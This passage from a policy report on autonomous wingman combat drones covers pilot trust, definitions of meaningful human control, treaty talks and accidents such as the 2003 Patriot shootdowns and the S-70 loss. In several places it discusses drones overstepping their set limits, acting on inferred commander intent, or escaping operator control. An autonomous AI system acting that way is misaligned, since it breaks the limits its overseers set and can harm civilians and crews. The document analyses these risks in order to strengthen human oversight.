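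Neither measure shows whether the trust is justified, because neither compares it with how often the software is wrong. Dudek made that comparison in another simulator test. The eight pilots had to choose the attack direction and fuze setting for targets surrounded by other objects, some of them neutral. One program suggested settings in advance, and another flagged choices it rated as poor after the pilots had made them. Dudek made both programs give wrong advice on four of 24 targets.

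The pilots rated the program that made suggestions as slightly more reliable and trustworthy than the one that criticized their settings, even though both were wrong equally often. They may have mistaken convenience for accuracy, because the suggestion program was also quicker to use, with a median of 6.3 seconds per attack compared with 10.6. They sent few wrong settings with either program, four out of 160 with suggestions and five with criticism. But three of the five errors with criticism happened because pilots adopted faulty advice without checking it. The critic was designed to make pilots think first, but in eight cases they knowingly entered a poor setting just to get its answer.

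The high trust that Heilemann and colleagues found is harder to interpret because they had not built failures into the drones' software, though they recommended doing so in future studies. Their pilots relied on the drones and kept monitoring to a minimum. This was a sensible way to save time in the simulator, but the same habit could let a fault go unnoticed in a real aircraft.

One possible remedy is to monitor the pilot as well as the drones. Schwerd and Schulte's *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* describes a cockpit that tracks the pilot's eyes, estimates what the pilot has missed and gives an alert. This could shorten the waits that Cummings and Mitchell found, which came mostly from unnoticed problems. It would help less with problems that the pilot has seen but misunderstood, because looking at a symbol does not prove that the pilot understands it.

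### When a drone does something unexpected

Supervisors find it hardest to judge how far to trust a drone when it surprises them. Dudek ran a full-mission test with six pilots, who found the drones' behaviour somewhat harder to predict than to understand afterwards. One drone flew within range of an air-defence site to attack an enemy aircraft, and a pilot complained that it had broken the rule that survival comes before the task.

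Search describes a simpler surprise from a live flight. The software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and work out for itself which way to turn to stay there. A person or an ordinary autopilot would find this easy, but the aircraft turned inappropriately. Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, which reduced the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. The team also had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat would not have.

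The turn was a mistake, but Search argues that not every unexpected action is one. Air forces buy such software partly because it can find solutions that nobody programmed. For instance, if one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot will make a small change to the route, but the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. That could be a clever adaptation or a fault. Under existing manuals, crews learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, so they would probably stop the drone in either case.

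Search therefore proposes an "agent manual" for supervisors of such software, whatever aircraft it flies. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, but he says that no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a drone that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". His manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, because a program might switch easily between mission types but struggle with an area that is not rectangular. It would use simulator results to show how reliable the software is at each task, and would rate a task as harder when the supervisor has little time to give orders.

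The approach depends on turning those results into something a pilot can use in seconds. One possible rule is to override the drone if

chance of a malfunction × harm if the pilot leaves it alone > chance that the behaviour is sound × benefit lost by overriding it

If a collision would be 50 times as bad as losing a useful manoeuvre, the pilot should override the drone when the chance of a malfunction is above about 2%. If the drone is alone over the sea, and a malfunction would be only as bad as an unnecessary override, the threshold rises to 50%. The same unexpected turn could therefore justify intervention near a friendly fighter but not 50 kilometres away from one. Pilots could learn a few such thresholds in training, because they will not calculate them during a dogfight.

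The chance of a malfunction is the hardest part to estimate. Simulator results may not hold when jamming degrades the sensors, and Search notes that a bug in the latest update can cause a failure no matter how much training data was used. An air force that updates its drones' software often would have to repeat the tests and revise the manual just as often, or its crews would be relying on figures for an outdated version.

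Pilots also have much less reason to tolerate surprises in a drone's use of weapons than in its manoeuvres. Search expects that software could one day control everything from engine start to the return to base, except target selection and the use of weapons. A pilot can let an odd turn continue for ten seconds to see whether it makes sense, but cannot do the same once the drone has fired a missile. A pilot who receives a request from a drone to fire at an unexpected aircraft should refuse until the reason is clear, even though this will sometimes mean losing a good shot.

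## What meaningful human control requires

A pilot who approves a drone's shot may still have little control over the attack. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase *meaningful human control* for the control people ought to have over each use of force, but they disagree about what a person must know and do to have it, and when.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in a paper on the British government's policy on autonomous weapons. The group takes its name from the article of the First Additional Protocol that obliges states to review new weapons. It wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. The phrase spread partly because governments that had not yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon is could still use it to discuss what people must do.

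That November the group explained that the people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. It also said that a person must start the attack with a deliberate act, and that those responsible must answer for the outcome.

The word "individual" is important because if one "attack" could cover everything a drone does in an evening, a single approval at takeoff would satisfy the rule.

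### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose that at 14:00 a fighter pilot authorises a drone to attack air-defence radars in a certain zone for ten minutes. The pilot knows of three, all mounted on vehicles in open country. At 14:02 one drives off, and at 14:07 it stops beside a hospital 3 kilometres away and starts transmitting. The drone detects it a minute later. The radar still fits the target type, zone and time that the pilot authorised.

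The radar is also still a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts military radars as military objectives "by nature", unlike a bridge, which becomes one only through its use or location. But the harm to patients could be excessive for the sake of destroying one radar, and the attackers must call off the attack if that becomes apparent. They still have duties to the patients even if the enemy broke the law by using the hospital as a shield.

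The drone can send the pilot a picture over a working data link, and the pilot can then cancel the attack, but if the enemy is jamming the link, no one who could weigh the danger will know about it.

Under US policy, this order makes the drone an autonomous weapon. If the pilot had picked the same three radars one by one, the drone would be semi-autonomous, but the patients would be in the same danger. Knowing who selected the target is therefore not enough to establish whether anyone controls the harm to people near it.

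According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. This includes changes that the user could reasonably foresee, and a radar on wheels will foreseeably move. At 36 kilometres an hour it can travel 6 kilometres in ten minutes, so the pilot would have to consider every hospital, school and block of flats in a circle of about 113 square kilometres around each radar. A five-minute order would cut the circle to a quarter of that size. The pilot could also work backwards from the nearest building that would make an attack unlawful:

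longest safe order = distance to the building ÷ speed of the target = 3 km ÷ 36 km/h = 5 minutes

A careful planner would subtract a margin for the missile's flight time, its blast, and uncertainty about where the radar started. The ten-minute order fails this test even without that margin.

### Four accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both shaped Pentagon policy, listed three components of such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers must have built and tested the weapon, and trainers must have prepared the operators, so that control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against setting a standard that most weapons in history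 would have failed.

On their account, control over the radar attack depends mainly on what the pilot knew at 14:00. If a hospital was 3 kilometres from the mobile radar, the pilot lacked the information to ensure that a ten-minute order was lawful. The same order could meet that standard with the nearest hospital 20 kilometres away, even if the link failed a second later.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing in 2016 for Article 36, the group Moyes helps to run, added that people must have a chance to intervene. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context, and accountability to a certain standard. They also wanted people to be able to act and intervene in time, so the pilot would need a way to learn about the hospital after 14:07 and stop the drone. Roff and Moyes worried that militaries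 might stretch the word "attack" to cover more and more targets, as a zone order does.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), set two conditions that do not mention a link or a button:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
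- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understood what it could do and understood that others could fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

A drone that homes on any radar signal fails the tracking condition because the hospital's presence does not affect what it does. A drone that recognises the hospital and holds its fire could meet the condition even with nobody watching it. Better software could therefore increase human control. This seems odd at first but is defensible, since a guard dog that stops at the garden gate is under better control than one that does not, even while its owner is asleep.

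It is hard to say how much "responding to reasons" demands. A list of hospital coordinates would protect this hospital but not a clinic that doctors opened in a school yesterday. Tracing is also hard to satisfy. An engineer may know that the software ignores buildings but not expect to answer for an attack, while the pilot expects to answer for it but doesn't know about the flaw, so neither of them alone meets the condition.

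Merel Ekelhof bases her argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) on how air forces already work. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target, and relies on analysts, lawyers and planners who studied it earlier. Ekelhof argues that human control is spread over this whole targeting process, so looking only at the person who releases the weapon is misleading. In the radar case, she would look at whoever drew the zone, checked it for hospitals and chose ten minutes.

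This account is the most realistic of the four, and it locates the mistake correctly, since the pilot may only have passed on a badly designed order. But planning works best for targets that don't move. When many people share control, each may also assume that someone else has checked, as may have happened with the outdated record of the school in Minab.

### Human judgment and human command

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its weapons directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva it argued that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. One advantage of judgment as a standard is that a person can exercise it over a weapon that nobody can recall, such as an ordinary missile in its last seconds of flight. However, a pilot who studies the map, considers the risk to a hospital and still chooses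 badly has also exercised judgment. The Pentagon decides whether the level of judgment was appropriate, so outsiders have little basis for assessing it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), four researchers based in Australia, propose a newer alternative in *Meaningful Human Command*. They define human control as requiring a person who can oversee a system directly and intervene. They object that an enemy will attack the link this depends on, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They also think the term has never had an agreed definition, although they list four elements that recur in the literature: training and clear information, a real chance to intervene, predictable technology, and accountability over the weapon's whole life. Their stated aim includes helping armed forces gain military advantages from AI, so they are not neutral either.

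Hepworth and colleagues would build on mission command, the practice where a commander sets the purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The ethicist Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a narrower idea, in which people would write "advance control directives" for a machine, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate more, letting the machine act on the commander's intent when its instructions don't cover a situation. Crews already direct wingman drones in flight with similar intent-based orders, which the proposal would turn into a standard of responsibility.

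Their own example, of an uncrewed vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital, shows the risk. The commander has told the vehicle to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, but the vehicle's request does not get through, so it takes the detour and the commander approves afterwards. This is sensible for an ambulance. But a drone that reasoned the same way might decide that destroying a radar served the commander's purpose better than obeying a limit on attacks near hospitals, and approval afterwards would not undo the harm to patients. Meaningful human command can work for weapons only if it separates the limits a machine may relax from those it may never relax.

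The paper also concedes that, of the main principles of mission command, mutual trust does not apply to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative apply only partly. These principles make it safe to let a human subordinate improvise.

None of these authors discussed the radar beside the hospital, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they wrote.

| Standard | The link works and the pilot sees the hospital | The link is jammed, but the drone holds fire near mapped hospitals | The link is jammed and the drone attacks any radar |
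| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Met | Met, if tests support relying on the map | Not met, because a hospital was within reach |
| Roff and Moyes | Met, if there is time to cancel | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene | Not met |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Met, if the pilot understands the drone | Met, if somebody understood its limits | Not met |
| Ekelhof | Met | Met, if planners checked the map | Not met, because planners let the order run too long |
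| Appropriate human judgment | Met | Probably met | Depends on the reviewers |
| Meaningful human command | Met | Met, if the drone may never relax the limit | Not met, if the commander's intent included sparing hospitals |

The standards differ most over the jammed drone with a map, which is the version an air force is most likely to build. Roff and Moyes have a point that a map cannot replace a person who notices something new. But an air force that insisted on a live link for every attack would also have to give up many existing missiles. The better requirement seems to be that a person must either be able to intervene or have set limits tight enough that nothing foreseeable would require intervention.

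### The case for a binding rule

The argument for making human control a legal duty has several parts, and a person can accept some without the others.

1. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful in its circumstances.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets strikes in circumstances its user does not fully know.
3. Its user can therefore obey the law only if limits on time, place and type of target make its possible strikes foreseeable.
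4. People have a moral claim not to have a machine select them for death.
5. Somebody must be fairly answerable for a wrongful attack, which requires a person who understood the weapon and could have prevented the harm.
6. Existing law does not spell out the necessary limits, and states will loosen them if left to themselves.
7. States should therefore adopt a binding rule that requires human control.

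The first premise has wide support. Treaty law expressly places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. In 2023 a group of government experts agreed that control over these weapons is needed to comply with the law, as an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General notes. The premise does not settle when a person must make the judgment. The ICRC argues that each strike is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the judgment must come before activation and cover everything that follows. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. If the attack on the radar began only when the drone chose its target at 14:08, no person judged that attack.

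The radar case supports the second and third premises, because a shorter order or an excluded area around the hospital would have made the result foreseeable.

Dignity is the most contested part. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a joint appeal in which António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". An ICRC expert said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Sceptics reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the artillery officer did consider them, or at least decided that somebody in that place should be attacked.

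Even if that answer succeeds, the dignity argument gives a much better reason to ban machines that attack infantry than to restrict drones that attack fighter jets. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. A drone searching for enemy fighters looks for the shape and radar signature of an aircraft, so the ban would not cover it, even though the pilot inside still dies.

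The accountability premise rests on the responsibility gap, which is narrower than Sparrow thought but still real. A clear legal limit on how long a zone order could last near civilians would help. A court could then ask who signed a ten-minute order when five minutes was the longest that could be safe, without having to work out what the drone's software "decided".

Governments disagree mostly about the sixth premise. If the first three follow from existing law, a treaty would seem to add nothing. The ICRC replies that states read the same law differently and that practice is changing. Today most autonomous weapons attack things such as missiles, radars and warships, under supervision and in places without civilians, but armies are expanding both the types of target and the places. The ICRC also cites weapons that states banned early, such as certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding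 lasers in the 1990s. Those examples make the argument look stronger than it is, because few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas most large air forces want more autonomy.

### Objections

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines might obey the laws of war better than people do. A drone has no life to protect, so it can wait longer to be sure of a target, and it could check every target against a list of hospitals without getting tired. This is a good reason to let software stop an attack but a much weaker reason to let it start one, since an air force can require both a person's approval and the software's check. Arkin's argument remains strong where waiting for a person would itself cause deaths, as when missiles are falling on a city. For combat between aircraft, there is no good evidence that software alone harms fewer civilians than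 software with a person. If there were, anyone who supports human control in order to protect civilians ought to change their mind, and only the arguments from dignity and accountability would remain.

Hepworth and colleagues' complaint about speed and jamming is partly a misunderstanding, because several of the accounts allow people to exercise control beforehand. But control beforehand also has a drawback, since a time limit can make an attack more likely to fail. Radar crews who fear an attack switch their radar on only briefly. If a radar transmits for a moment once every 30 minutes, at a time the attacker cannot predict, an order that lasts ten minutes has a one in three chance of catching the transmission, and an order that lasts five minutes has a one in six chance. The five-minute limit that protects the hospital therefore halves the chance of destroying the radar, which may go on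 to guide a missile at an aircraft.

While the link works, the pilot can recover most of this loss by checking the area and renewing the order. Planners can also exclude a circle around the hospital from the zone, a limit the drone can follow without a link. The loss is therefore greatest when the link is jammed and the zone is full of civilians, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

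**An enemy may not comply with rules on human control.** The duty to spare civilians still applies when the other side ignores it, but governments can stay out of treaties or leave them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may differ by only a line of software.

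This objection is serious for any rule that delays a response by seconds in a fight between aircraft, but less serious for the radar. An enemy who learns that drones never fire near hospitals will certainly park radars beside them. Human control still allows a strike on such a radar, but it requires a person to weigh the harm first, as the pilot of a crewed fighter would have to do.

"Meaningful human control" is a vague phrase, but military lawyers already work with words such as "excessive" and "feasible". A broad standard can be useful if more specific rules supplement it, for instance on how long an order may last. The more serious problem is that governments with opposite aims can all endorse the phrase. Hepworth and colleagues doubt that anyone can point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful use, while the ICRC already counts mines, some loitering munitions and ship-defence guns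 as autonomous weapons. Both claims are defensible because they rely on different definitions.

### What the experts agreed

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its group of experts, led by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument.

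The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) dropped the word "meaningful". Its working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 this had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

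According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft would have prohibited the use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It also listed measures for putting human judgement and control into practice, and required testing in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start negotiations but wanted it to ban weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, a limit that earlier drafts had contained.

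That second limit would not have protected the hospital, since a radar is military by nature wherever it is. The ICRC's broader proposal, to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, would have prevented the attack, but it would also rule out zone orders in most inhabited areas.

Shortly before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, in den Bosch explained parts of its definition that matter for wingman drones, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what its designers intended. Targets count as a specific group if people have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying one formation. A system that makes its own choice from a category of targets remains within the definition, because a category is not a specific group.

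This matches how American policy treats an order to attack "any radar in the zone". The two seem to differ on a drone whose software could choose its own targets but whose owner lets only pilots choose them. American policy would probably call that drone semi-autonomous, but on the chair's explanation its capability appears to bring it inside the definition, so an air force's promise not to use the function would probably not exempt it.

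Türkiye, where the Kızılelma was developed, put on record a narrow reading of the rest of the text. It said that the text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant direct control, and that one paragraph allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. A drone attacking the radar beside the hospital was acting within such limits, so on this reading a government could accept the whole text and still defend the ten-minute order.

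Supporters of a treaty were disappointed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records speeches from the following week in which Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. That loss matters more than the missing adjective, because a pilot could have used specific guidance to determine how long an order near a hospital may last.

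### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The most detailed account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, but the text then became weaker in stages.

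| When | What the proposal committed states to do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

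Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference eventually told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while Løvold called it non-committal. The previous mandate committed governments only to writing "elements". The new one commits them to writing a text, but any one of them can still stop that text from becoming law.

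### Where governments stand

The United States welcomed the September report, especially its definition and its paragraphs on control and human judgment. It asked for several more years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. At the November conference it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. This position fits a country that is buying such drones in large numbers and can change its own review process unilaterally.

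Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form, which would make any requirement for human control weak.

China's position has been harder to determine. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next step that everyone could accept, without saying whether it wanted a treaty. It had backed a ban in 2018, but with criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible. In a 2022 paper, China said that one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started. A ban limited to weapons with this characteristic would not cover a wingman drone with a working recall command.

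Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that support one or are open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation can mean strong or weak support, but the figure is consistent with the clear majority that Løvold describes.

The ICRC is neutral between warring sides, but it argues for limits on autonomous weapons. In a paper written as advocacy, the ICRC (2026) says it supports a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. After the November conference, it regretted the failure to agree on immediate treaty negotiations and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

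Among European countries that want such aircraft, **France** has explained its position most fully. It too supports two tiers, and said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, though it would work for one that everyone could join. One of the unfinished questions it named is how far a system may change its own mission parameters. The ambulance that exceeded its detour limit is an example of this problem, which will matter for whatever drone France builds to fly with the Rafale.

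Germany set out a two-tier approach with France and five other European countries in 2022. In 2026 Germany and France joined Belgium and Singapore in a working paper that, according to Panama, also mentioned another route to a protocol, under Article 8 of the CCW. The United Kingdom, which is developing a fighter with Italy and Japan, has long held that existing law is enough. In September it warmly welcomed the experts' report and wanted the work to continue in the CCW, but did not ask for a treaty. All three governments can easily support a ban on weapons beyond any human control, because none of them says it wants such weapons. The test of their commitment to human control will be whether they accept limits on drones they intend to buy, such as a maximum duration for zone orders.

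Countries that have lost patience with consensus could negotiate a treaty in other ways. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes how a majority of the CCW's parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. The UN General Assembly, where 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons after the 2023 appeal, could also start talks, and no single state has a veto there. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the work elsewhere. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries with the largest programmes. It could still apply to the French and German drones if those governments joined. A German pilot flying alongside American CCAs might then need permission from a person for a shot that the American drones could take without it.

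## Accidents with semi-autonomous combat aircraft

Requiring a person to approve each shot would not prevent every accident. In 2003, American soldiers approved the missile launches that killed three friendly airmen over Kuwait and Iraq.

In this section, an accident is harm that nobody in the chain of command intended. A missile strike on a friendly fighter is an accident even if the pilot meant to fire, because the pilot did not mean to hit a friendly aircraft. The loss of a wingman drone is not an accident if an enemy shot it down or a commander knowingly sent it into danger. Accidents can result from negligence, so calling an event an accident does not excuse anyone.

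| Kind of accident | Example | Who is most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the aircraft | The autopilot miscalculates and the drone crashes after takeoff | People on the ground |
| Collision | The drone turns into the fighter it accompanies | The fighter's crew |
| Attack on the wrong target | The drone's missile hits an airliner that software labelled a bomber | The people aboard the airliner |
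| Loss of control to an enemy | The drone obeys an enemy's false signals | The drone's own side |

An enemy controls a drone only if the enemy's signals determine what the drone does, for instance by spoofing its satellite navigation. Jamming alone does not give an enemy control.

### From a fault to harm

A fault, such as a dead transponder or a wrong number in the software, harms someone only if other things go wrong too. If the safeguards fail independently of each other,

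chance of harm = chance of a fault × chance that nobody notices × chance that nobody can stop it × chance that someone is in the way

Suppose a drone develops a dangerous fault on one flight in 100. The pilot fails to notice one fault in ten and fails to stop one in five of the rest. For simplicity, this example treats noticing and stopping as separate barriers that must both fail before the drone can harm anyone. If someone is in the way one time in 20, the drone harms somebody on one flight in 100,000. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot can neither see the fault nor stop the drone, so both barriers fail and the rate rises to one flight in 2,000.

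*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for weaknesses in human-machine teams during design. Engineers draw a diagram of every point where a person and the software exchange information, list how each exchange could fail, and trace the causes and effects of each failure. They can then see which steps dampen or amplify a failure. If a contact's label flickers between "friendly" and "hostile", a display that waits for steady evidence dampens the problem, while a weapon that fires as soon as the label reads "hostile" amplifies it. The paper demonstrates the method on an invented air traffic control system, so it is unknown how many real accidents the method would prevent.

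### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and its crew can approve or refuse a shot. The crew's position resembles that of a pilot whose drone has labelled a distant contact "hostile".

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, which form a causal chain.

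| Step | What went wrong | What could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Tornado did not identify itself | Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about | A cockpit warning, or a check with controllers after takeoff |
| The computer misclassified it | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Criteria based on the weapons Iraq had |
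| The crew did not catch the error | They had no direct link to their headquarters and little training on false alarms | A wider picture of the airspace |
| The crew fired | They had about a minute to decide, and their training told them to fire early | Waiting, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that software was acting alone.

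The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference, because a power failure could have stopped both signals.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the transponder and found that the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent. Both accounts can be true. But transponders fail, and a system that treats a missing signal as evidence of an enemy can make an ordinary fault deadly.

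On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles fired. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

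The three reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because operators with the same kind of radar, software and training tend to make the same mistakes. Two wingman drones that both label a contact "hostile" could mislead a pilot in the same way.

The Army had some warning that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the problem had appeared in a series of operational tests. Software updates did not fully fix it, and crews were never warned about it in training. Hawley, an Army psychologist, also describes a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". He traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

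American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board called the missile defence a "substantial success" despite the two fatal accidents and a third case in which a battery locked on to an American F-16. That judgement is defensible, because the nine missiles could have killed many people. The board still wanted crews to have more control over each engagement and to train for confusing and unexpected situations.

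### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed the vapour trails of two aircraft, one behind the other. The rear aircraft fired a missile that hit the one in front. Pictures of the wreckage confirmed that the target was a Russian S-70 drone, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024). Most sources thought the attacker was an Su-57, the fighter that the S-70 is meant to accompany.

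The cause is less certain. Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure* reports British defence intelligence's judgement that Russia had probably lost control of the drone and fired only after failing to regain it. Analysts quoted in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* suspected Ukrainian jamming. Neither government had commented officially, and a software fault would also fit the videos. Nothing suggests that Ukraine was steering the drone, so Russia appears to have lost the aircraft without an enemy taking control of it.

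The Russian pilot shot the drone down deliberately, as a last safeguard after an accidental loss of control. The drone had not responded to its operators' commands or turned for home. Shooting it down kept Ukraine from capturing it intact, but the wreckage fell where Ukrainian investigators could collect it. The wreckage included munitions, which Janes took as a sign that the drone was on a combat mission.

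An air force should not rely on a safeguard that requires an armed fighter close to the drone, possibly within range of enemy air defences. Sparing pilots that danger is a main reason for buying wingman drones.

### The crash in the American programme

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' CCA prototype, crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in California. The crash injured nobody, but the aircraft was a total loss. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which describes a joint review with the Air Force.

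The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft would balance. An autopilot using the wrong centre of gravity can move the control surfaces too far or not far enough, and just after takeoff the aircraft has little height to recover. General Atomics' president traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The company's long experience with the MQ-9 therefore offers only limited reassurance about the new aircraft.

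Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy software, which is separate from the mission autonomy software that carries out tactical tasks. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a public database, instead describes a malfunction of the drone's AI system. The later finding about the autopilot is better evidence, so the crash reveals little about whether software can be trusted to choose tactics or identify targets.

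General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. Meanwhile, the Air Force kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A. Colonel Helfrich, the official in charge of buying fighters, said the response supported accepting risk in testing rather than in operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. About ten weeks after the crash, the Air Force ordered both designs into production (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*).

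Helfrich's argument is reasonable. Finding a fault through a crash at a company airfield, with nobody aboard, is less harmful than discovering it in a war, where it could destroy several drones. But this applies only to faults that testing can trigger. An aircraft's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and fires missiles, so the autopilot has to work correctly with every load. The YFQ-42's missile launch from its internal bay in late 2026 is some evidence that the corrected software can handle one such change.

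### Collision and enemy control

The US Marine Corps has pointed to the danger of drones hitting the crewed aircraft they accompany. Distance is the best protection. If a drone flying alongside a fighter at 900 kilometres an hour develops a fault that turns it 5 degrees towards the fighter, the gap closes at about 22 metres a second. From 150 metres away, the drone reaches the fighter's path in about seven seconds, which gives a busy pilot almost no time to react. From a kilometre away, it takes 46 seconds.

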